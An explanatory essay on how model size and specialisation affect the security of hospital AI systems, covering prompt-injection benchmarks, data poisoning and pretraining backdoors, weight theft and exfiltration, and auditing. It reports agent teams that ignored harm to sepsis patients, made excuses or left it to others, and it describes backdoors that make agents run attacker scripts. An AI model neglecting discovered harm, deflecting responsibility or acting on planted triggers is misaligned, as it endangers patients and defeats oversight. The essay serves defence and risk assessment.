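The general agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" because it lets an attacker steal data. The invoice reader still reads text from strangers, but it can't search a mailbox or send anything out. Its weakest field is probably the invoice number, which accepts free text. If another model processes that field later, an attacker could use a long enough entry to pass instructions to it.

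A model's permissions can matter more than its resistance to hidden instructions. Suppose the order is for $20,000, so an attack on the invoice reader can cost at most $1,000. If a small model follows hidden instructions 20% of the time, the expected loss per malicious invoice is at most $200. A general agent running on a frontier model might follow them only 1% of the time, but if it can pay out up to $200,000, the expected loss could reach $2,000. Using the frontier model in the invoice reader, where the $1,000 cap still applies, would reduce the expected loss to at most $10.

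### Limits that work with any model

None of the invoice reader's limits depends on the model's size or training. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models suit agents partly because an agent's prompts already restrict a general model to a small part of its skills. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but prompts are a weak security barrier because an injected instruction can override them. The paper also recommends a small model trained on one output format, since a general model may occasionally answer in a different one. Software that rejects any output except the five fields gives the hospital the same assurance with either model.

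Some jobs need more freedom than five fields allow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for them called CaMeL:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model extracts information from emails and web pages, but can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

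In CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, the model that writes the agent's program never reads emails, so a malicious email can't add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL can't prevent an email from causing a false summary, because writing a summary is part of the permitted work.

The same model can also be far easier to hijack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

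The model was the same in both tests, so its parameter count can't explain the difference. But the settings differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from having fewer permissions. A coding agent that can run commands could also do more damage than an agent that can only click on a booking form.

### Does training for one job narrow the model?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to do one job well, but it doesn't require the model to forget how to do others. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used artificial tasks to study small models whose internal workings they could examine. Fine-tuning often left the original abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the models used them. A little more training brought back abilities that had apparently been lost. Similarly,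 Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning didn't significantly change what GPT-J already knew.

A hospital's model for writing discharge letters may therefore still be able to write a scam email. The hospital can check by giving the finished model requests unrelated to discharge letters.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning on it, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, so the effect isn't limited to small or locally run models. High learning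 rates and small batches made it worse.

The format of harmless training data matters too. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary training sets for examples that affected a Llama 2 chat model much as harmful ones do. After fine-tuning on 100 of these, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. Invoices and medication lists have a similar format, though the study did not test them.

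Weaker refusals matter much less for the invoice reader than for a chatbot that answers patients, because a model that can output only five fields can't give anyone instructions for making a weapon.

### A specialist that never learned to follow instructions

Specialisation can narrow a model further if it starts from a base model, which has been pretrained but hasn't learned to follow instructions. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) tested this. The researchers had an ordinary chat model perform a single task, such as summarising, on many documents. They then fine-tuned a base model on the documents and the results, without including any instructions. The finished model treats whatever it receives as material to process, so a summarising model would treat a sentence such as "ignore the above and do this" as more text to summarise.

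Across seven tasks, the best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against these specialists, compared with 87% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is the strongest evidence that a narrow job can make the model itself more resistant. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is a 2023 chat model, and newer ones resist prompt injection far better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also warns that attacks which adapt to a defence have broken several defences that were originally reported to stop every attack. The method also gives up the main convenience of a chat model, because changing the job means training a new model.

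### Models with less knowledge or fewer permitted answers

Developers can instead leave unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material.

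Filtering removes knowledge, but not the tendency to follow instructions. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Prompt injection works the same way, because the attacker supplies the instructions and relies on the model to follow them. A model needs no special knowledge to change an amount from $980 to $9,800. Most hospitals also can't afford to pretrain a model on filtered data, so they would have to find a suitable one that somebody else had trained.

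Another approach leaves the model unchanged and limits which answers can leave the system. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), Emde, Paren and colleagues pair a general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted subject. For a prompt x, the system draws an answer y of N tokens from L and releases it only if

log₂ L(y | x) − log₂ G(y) ≤ kN

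where k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times, and then refuses. The probability of releasing any particular answer is therefore at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The guide model never processes the prompt, so an attacker can't change G(y) by rewording the request.

Suppose k is 3 and the system makes one attempt. The general model gives each token of a 100-token discharge summary a probability of 1/2, and the guide gives each token 1/4. Their log-probabilities differ by 1 bit per token, which is below the limit of 3, so the summary passes. A jailbreak then makes the general model write a 100-token scam email, again with a probability of 1/2 per token, but the guide gives each token about 1/1,000, or 2⁻¹⁰. The difference is now 9 bits per token, so the system rejects the email. Whatever the prompt, the chance of releasing that exact email is at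 most 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁷⁰⁰.

The bound applies to one exact text, so the chance of releasing at least one scam email is higher. The system also needs the general model's probabilities, which hosted services often don't provide in full. More fundamentally, a discharge summary with the wrong dose resembles a correct one, so the guide would probably not block it.

### Attacks that stay within the job

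The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested this kind of harm. Attacks on 13 frontier models worked between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. The organisers chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. For example, attackers had to get an agent checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. They had to get a coding agent fixing a bug to add a backdoor to the program.

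Limiting each agent to a narrow job would not have excluded these actions. An agent that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read, one that fixes code has to edit it, and the invoice reader has to be able to enter an amount. The organisers didn't vary how closely the harmful action matched the job, so their results can't show how many other attacks a narrow job would have stopped.

Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. But they could place text in only one email, file or page, and the agent had only one turn to respond. Attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools such as email or payment services, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% on coding agents.

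More capable models were hijacked slightly less often, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the GPQA science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its resistance than its general capability.

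Within the Claude family, the higher tiers resisted attacks better, but Haiku 4.5, the lowest tier, ran with written reasoning turned on, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 ran without it. In a separate test, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. If reasoning also helps Claude models resist attacks, the competition may have understated how much weaker Haiku is.

Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each of the other models. None of the attacks they had collected against Qwen3 VL, a large open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A hospital using a less robust model therefore has to worry about both simpler attacks and those developed for frontier models.

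*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition that also found little connection between size and robustness. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 frontier models in March and April 2025. The paper notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2% respectively. These rates aren't comparable with the 2026 figures because a session could include several attempts.

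For a narrow system, the difference between direct and hidden instructions matters more than the overall rate. Restricting the invoice reader to finance staff would stop strangers from typing instructions to it, but they could still hide instructions in the invoices they send.

### Injection rates for current models

Frontier models have improved since the 2026 competition. The Decoder reports results for several Claude models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions. OpenAI uses its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 figures, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the GPT-6 figure.

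| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's own | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's own | 2.94% |
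| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 2.87% |

The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models depends on the test. Sol, the flagship, did worst on OpenAI's test, but the order was the opposite on Gray Swan's benchmark. Higher tiers therefore don't always have the advantage they have in the Claude 4.5 family.

Later models appear to be even better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside injection benchmark, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

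Repeated attempts can raise a low attack success rate considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%. The attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others.

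Buyers can't easily compare how well developers' models resist prompt injection, because each developer publishes different information. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in mid-2026. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent for Opus 4.8 and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks on connected services. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

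Small agents are harder still to assess, because both competitions concentrated on frontier models. A low attack success rate for a small model could also be misleading. In the original tests of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 97 agent tasks, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. A small model that can't follow an attacker's instruction to send money may also be unable to pay the right supplier. A hospital should therefore measure how often the model completes its work as well as how often attacks succeed.

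### Replacing one generalist with many specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends building agents from small specialised models "Lego-like", adding a new one for each new skill, and argues that such systems are easier to debug and deploy. Suppose the hospital uses six specialised models to produce a discharge letter, including one that extracts diagnoses, one that lists medicines and one that checks doses. If every model can exchange messages with every other, there are 15 connections to secure. Arranging them in a chain reduces this to five handovers, but information can be lost at each. If an allergy warning has a 98% chance of being passed on at each handover, it has about a 90% chance of reaching the end (0.98⁵).

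Handovers can also spread an attack. If a referral letter hijacks the first specialist, its output may contain instructions for the second, which may treat them as trusted because they come from inside the hospital. The six models may share weaknesses, because the hospital would probably fine-tune them from the same base model, and Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks often transfer between models with the same pretraining.

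Teams of agents can act less safely even when nobody is attacking them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that couldn't message one another.

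The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 patients at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

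Teams usually sacrificed more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

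Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, made excuses or left it to another agent. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

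Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the team's average score by 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32.

Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the study doesn't show how a team of small specialists would behave. Such a team could do worse. The Claude agents could recognise a problem outside their own part of the work, but often didn't act on it. A model trained only to list medicines might not recognise the problem at all.

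Dividing a system still makes sense where it separates outside text from powerful tools, as CaMeL does. The hospital gains much less security by splitting a job among models that all have the same permissions. The fix that worked for the Claude teams also conflicts with least privilege, because the safety lead could change any file, so an attacker who hijacked that agent would control the whole project. The hospital could reduce this risk by letting its safety lead inspect every step and stop a letter or payment, but not write or send one.

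## Are small models easier to poison, steal or tamper with?

Small models aren't clearly easier to poison than large ones. An attacker may need about the same number of planted documents to poison either, and larger models usually learn bad behaviour faster during fine-tuning. How easy a model is to steal or repair depends mostly on where it runs. Anyone can take apart a model on their own phone, and its developer can't fix every installed copy at once.

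### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until it saw the trigger, then produced gibberish.

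The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table's last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed under the old assumption, with a share of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
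| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. A likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in clean text, so extra clean text doesn't contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a bigger dataset helps the attacker, because it draws on more websites where someone could plant them.

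The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These were simple behaviours, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model write gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The researchers also didn't test whether a fault planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the fault.

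### More complex attacks

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They planted documents in the pretraining data of three models, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The documents looked like ordinary technical notes but stated that a certain trigger called for downloading and running a script from the attacker's website.

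One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
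| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The larger models were more vulnerable even though all three had the same amount of pretraining text. But the attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every kind of poisoning.

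In another experiment, poisoning had a less lasting effect on larger models. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, models with 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters both preferred the favoured company about 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one.

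The form of the poison may explain part of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues planted sample questions and answers. When Hu and colleagues planted sample conversations instead of statements of a rule, their folder-path attack on the largest model worked only 3.2% of the time. Clean fine-tuning may easily replace a way of answering but leave in place a false belief about a rare situation. But the attack with sample conversations also grew stronger with model size, so the form of the poison can't explain all of the disagreement.

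Dilution does help against an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the loss of quality Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it trains. If a were 1.5, doubling the clean data would reduce the damage by about 65%.

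### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Larger models are usually more susceptible to bad fine-tuning data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. The larger models generally learned more from politically slanted answers and from answers to dangerous requests. They also seemed to learn more from examples of insecure code tied to a particular year, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13).

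Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less of the bad behaviour. This may be because its smallest version was unusually vulnerable, or because of how Google used distillation to train the family.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues note that in a second experiment in the same paper, which aimed to make models fail at other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

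Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes causes broad misbehaviour that was absent from the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in the largest. The models learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem.

Hosted fine-tuning services can screen for poisoned training data, but not perfectly. In 2024, OpenAI's checks blocked the versions of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful answers. The researchers then added a jailbreak to the harmful examples and mixed them into a dataset that was 98% harmless text. The model trained on this dataset passed the checks and refused only 4% of harmful requests that used the jailbreak, compared with 94% before fine-tuning.

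### Who can reach a specialist's training data?

An outsider can plant text in public training data by posting comments on web pages. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived an open developer's filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Commenting software could do that, although many websites might block it.

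A hospital's clinical notes are much harder for a stranger to reach. But an insider needs far less effort, because the collection is small and nearly all of it goes into training. If 100 poisoned examples were enough, as in the 2023 experiment, an employee would have to alter only 1% of a set of 10,000 notes. A company that transcribes doctors' dictation, or an intruder in its systems, could do the same. If the hospital also trains on referral letters, outsiders can contribute text by writing to the hospital.

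A specialised dataset can also distort a model even if nobody has tampered with it. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a politically balanced news editor but accidentally collects too many articles from one side. A hospital could make a similar mistake if many of the notes it used for training came from one doctor who overprescribed an antibiotic.

Public data on a narrow subject may be easier to poison than the web as a whole. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the text available in less common languages. The same could be true of text about a rare disease that only a few hundred web pages cover.

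### Faults inherited from a base model

A hospital that fine-tunes a public model starts with whatever that model learned from the web, so checking its own notes isn't enough to rule out poisoning. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors that survived three stages of clean training, and the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model. Later training on correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning weakened the attack, but its success rate stayed above 50%.

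*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that further training on ordinary tasks did little to change how often models misbehaved. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are often less durable, according to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026). A specialised model can therefore keep its base model's hidden faults but refuse fewer harmful requests.

Attackers can also use a public base model to find weaknesses in the specialised models built from it. *SoK*, a review of AI security on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that identified the public models behind Android apps and used similar models to design misleading inputs. The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps. Most of the models in these apps were not language models, but the jailbreak tests by Chang and colleagues suggest a similar risk for chatbots.

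Customers of a hosted frontier model also inherit its faults, since frontier developers train on web text too. But those developers control both the pretraining data and the later training, while a hospital usually has to accept the base model as it is.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying the owner, practise attacks on it in private, and alter it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a provider's usage logs and terms of service don't cover a model running on somebody else's computer. The thief can also try to recover personal data the model memorised, which is probably the main worry for a hospital that fine-tuned a free public model.

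Extracting models from phone apps has often been easy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption. The researchers also ran a small sample of the apps that did use encryption, and extracted models from about two-thirds of them by reading the phone's memory after the app had decrypted the model. Apps often shared models, so the 18 distinct models extracted this way appeared in 347 apps.

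*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that one team later extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and that a tool called DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Most of these models did jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Language models on phones have the same basic weakness, because the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them.

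Stealing a model from your own phone is much easier than changing the model on someone else's. Hua, Wang and colleagues (*MalModel*, 2026) hid malicious code in models and report that the attack was feasible against 41% of the apps with on-device models. But to harm other people, an attacker must get them to install the altered app or find another way into their phones. *FlexServe* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over the core of a phone's operating system can steal the model's weights and the user's data.

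App developers can make theft harder by disguising the model's structure, or by running it in a protected part of the processor, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes. A watermark in the weights can help an owner prove that a copy was stolen, but doesn't prevent the theft. The simplest protection is to keep the model on a server. If a hospital does this, a thief can't copy the model from a lost phone, whatever the model's size.

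### Stealing a frontier model

The weights of a frontier model are a much more valuable target than those of a small model, because they are very expensive to train and governments may want them. They are also harder to reach, because their developer can keep them in guarded data centres and watch what leaves the network. Larger files also take longer to smuggle out. At 10 megabits a second, a 6-gigabyte model would take 80 minutes to copy, while the 595 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 would take about five and a half days.

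Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an intruder who has already broken into a provider's server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's normal answers to fake customers. The time this takes, in days, is

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller the thief can compress them, E is the data sent to each customer per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of that data that can hide the weights. If the defender has a probability p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, for example, a theft lasting 160 days would succeed about 20% of the time, and one lasting 10 days about 90%.

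A thief can compress a model much more than someone who needs to run it immediately, because the thief can retrain it later to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and, after retraining, lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Larger models may compress even better. The researchers suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama could shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the model worked afterwards. If they are right, the size of frontier models protects their weights from theft less than it appears to.

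### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't get the weights can send questions to a model and train a copy on the answers. For very simple models, the copy can be exact. A logistic classifier, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds the results, gives a probability p that satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query therefore gives the attacker one equation in d + 1 unknown numbers. If the service returns exact probabilities, the attacker can find them all with d + 1 well-chosen queries.

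Nobody knows how to recover a whole language model through its public interface. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who recovered the final layer of one this way, but say copies trained on a model's answers usually perform much worse than the original.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how the cost of copying a model changes with its size or breadth. Breadth probably matters more, because the attacker needs examples of everything the copy should do. Suppose someone wants to copy how a hosted model reads invoices, using 10,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each. Sending them would cost $25 at the $2.50 per million input tokens that Zhang and colleagues quote for GPT-5.4, and the answers would cost extra. Sending examples for 1,000 equally demanding tasks would cost $25,000, and the copy could still fail on tasks that combine several skills.

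A narrow model is therefore probably cheaper to copy completely, but someone copying a frontier model may want only one of its skills. The hospital's own specialist model is better protected because outsiders can't query it unless the hospital puts it on a public website.

### Checking a downloaded model

Some downloadable models are stored in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file, before anyone uses the model. An attacker can upload a malicious file of this kind to a model-sharing site under a name that resembles a well-known model's. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove this danger, but the numbers themselves can still encode a backdoor.

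A digital signature lets a hospital check that nobody has changed a model file since the publisher signed it. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature will still be valid if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, so the hospital would also need to know the model's provenance, meaning where its training data came from and who altered the model afterwards. Provenance matters especially for the many modified and compressed versions that other users upload, because the original developer's signature doesn't cover them.

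Publishing the training data makes provenance easier to check, but it also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues note that developers of fully open models often release their filtering tools too, so an attacker can test poisoned text against the filters before posting it.

### Repairing one model or thousands of copies

When a provider finds a fault in a hosted model, it can replace the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the fix with their next request. The developer of an app that runs its model on the phone has to wait for users to install an update. If 100,000 people have the app and 95% of them update within a month, 5,000 will still have the faulty model. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy.

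Small models are more likely to end up on thousands of devices, but a small model on one hospital server needs only one replacement, as does Hokkaido University Hospital's trillion-parameter model. Local copies also have the advantage that they don't change until their owner replaces them, while a provider's update could change how a hosted model writes discharge letters before the hospital has tested the update.

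Fine-tuning makes repairs slower. If the developer of the base model releases a corrected version, the hospital has to fine-tune it on the notes again and check the result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends repeating the same safety, privacy and jailbreak tests after every such change.

A backdoor is also harder to repair than a software bug because it has no faulty line of code to correct. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the model can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands. The hospital's invoice reader is already restricted in this way. If its base model contained their backdoor, the model could write the malicious command into the invoice number field, but the surrounding software wouldn't run it. The gibberish backdoor could still stop the invoice reader from working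 until the hospital replaced the model.

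## Are smaller models easier to audit?

A narrow job helps auditors more than a small parameter count does. A limited set of training data is easier to search, and a fixed set of outputs is easier to test. Small size helps mainly when auditors examine a model's internal calculations or try to prove something about them, but a model with a billion parameters is still far too large for a full proof. Audits can miss a backdoor in a model of any size, because a malicious developer may be able to hide one so well that nobody could feasibly detect it.

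### Tracing the training data

The hospital can record where each of its 10,000 fine-tuning notes came from, who wrote it and what staff removed from it. If the finished model recommends an outdated dose, staff can search the notes for that dose. One person reading a note every two minutes would finish the collection in about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. At the same speed, 2 trillion tokens of web text would take about 133 million hours. Software can search a collection that large, but only for things someone thinks to look for.

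A model's size makes little difference to how easily its training data can be audited. The Pythia models, for example, were all trained on the Pile, so the same documentation covers the smallest and the largest. Specialisation helps if a model was trained only on specialised text, as Stanford's BioMedLM was on medical papers. But most specialised models start from a general base model, and the developers of popular ones such as Qwen and Llama don't publish their pretraining data. If a hospital fine-tuned a base model trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 5 million tokens of its own notes, those notes would be about 0.00025% of the finished model's training text.

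Even complete records don't show how a model will behave, so an auditor also has to test the model. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on identical data can fail on different jailbreaks.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that its invoice reader makes mistakes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital needs enough tests to make an error-free result unlikely if p is 1 in 1,000 or higher:

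0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

An auditor needs about 3,000 error-free tests to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 tests in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million error-free tests.

The invoice reader is practical to test because its output is five fields. The hospital can run 3,000 old invoices through it and use ordinary software to compare the results with its payment records. Discharge letters can be right or wrong in many more ways, so a doctor would have to read each one. At five minutes per letter, 3,000 letters would take 250 hours. A frontier model that filled in the same five fields would be just as easy to test as the small one.

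An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for an important group. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort referral letters, and 1 in 50 is urgent. A random sample of 3,000 letters would contain about 60 urgent ones. If the model sorted all 60 correctly, it could still be missing up to 4.9% of urgent letters. The hospital would have to test about 3,000 urgent letters to lower that limit to 0.1%.

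The results apply only to the version the hospital tested, and hosted models can change or disappear. Pal notes that Google had retired all Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025, and that some of the models in the jailbreak study may no longer be available for an exact rerun. Pal reached several models through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default chooses a provider based on availability, price and performance, so two runs of the same test could go to different companies' servers. A hospital can avoid these problems by hosting a model of any size itself.

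### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of those the model will process, but an attacker doesn't choose invoices at random. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one ordinary invoice in a million. A set of 3,000 random tests would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. The conclusion about ordinary invoices would still be correct, but an attacker who knew the phrase could make the model fail every time.

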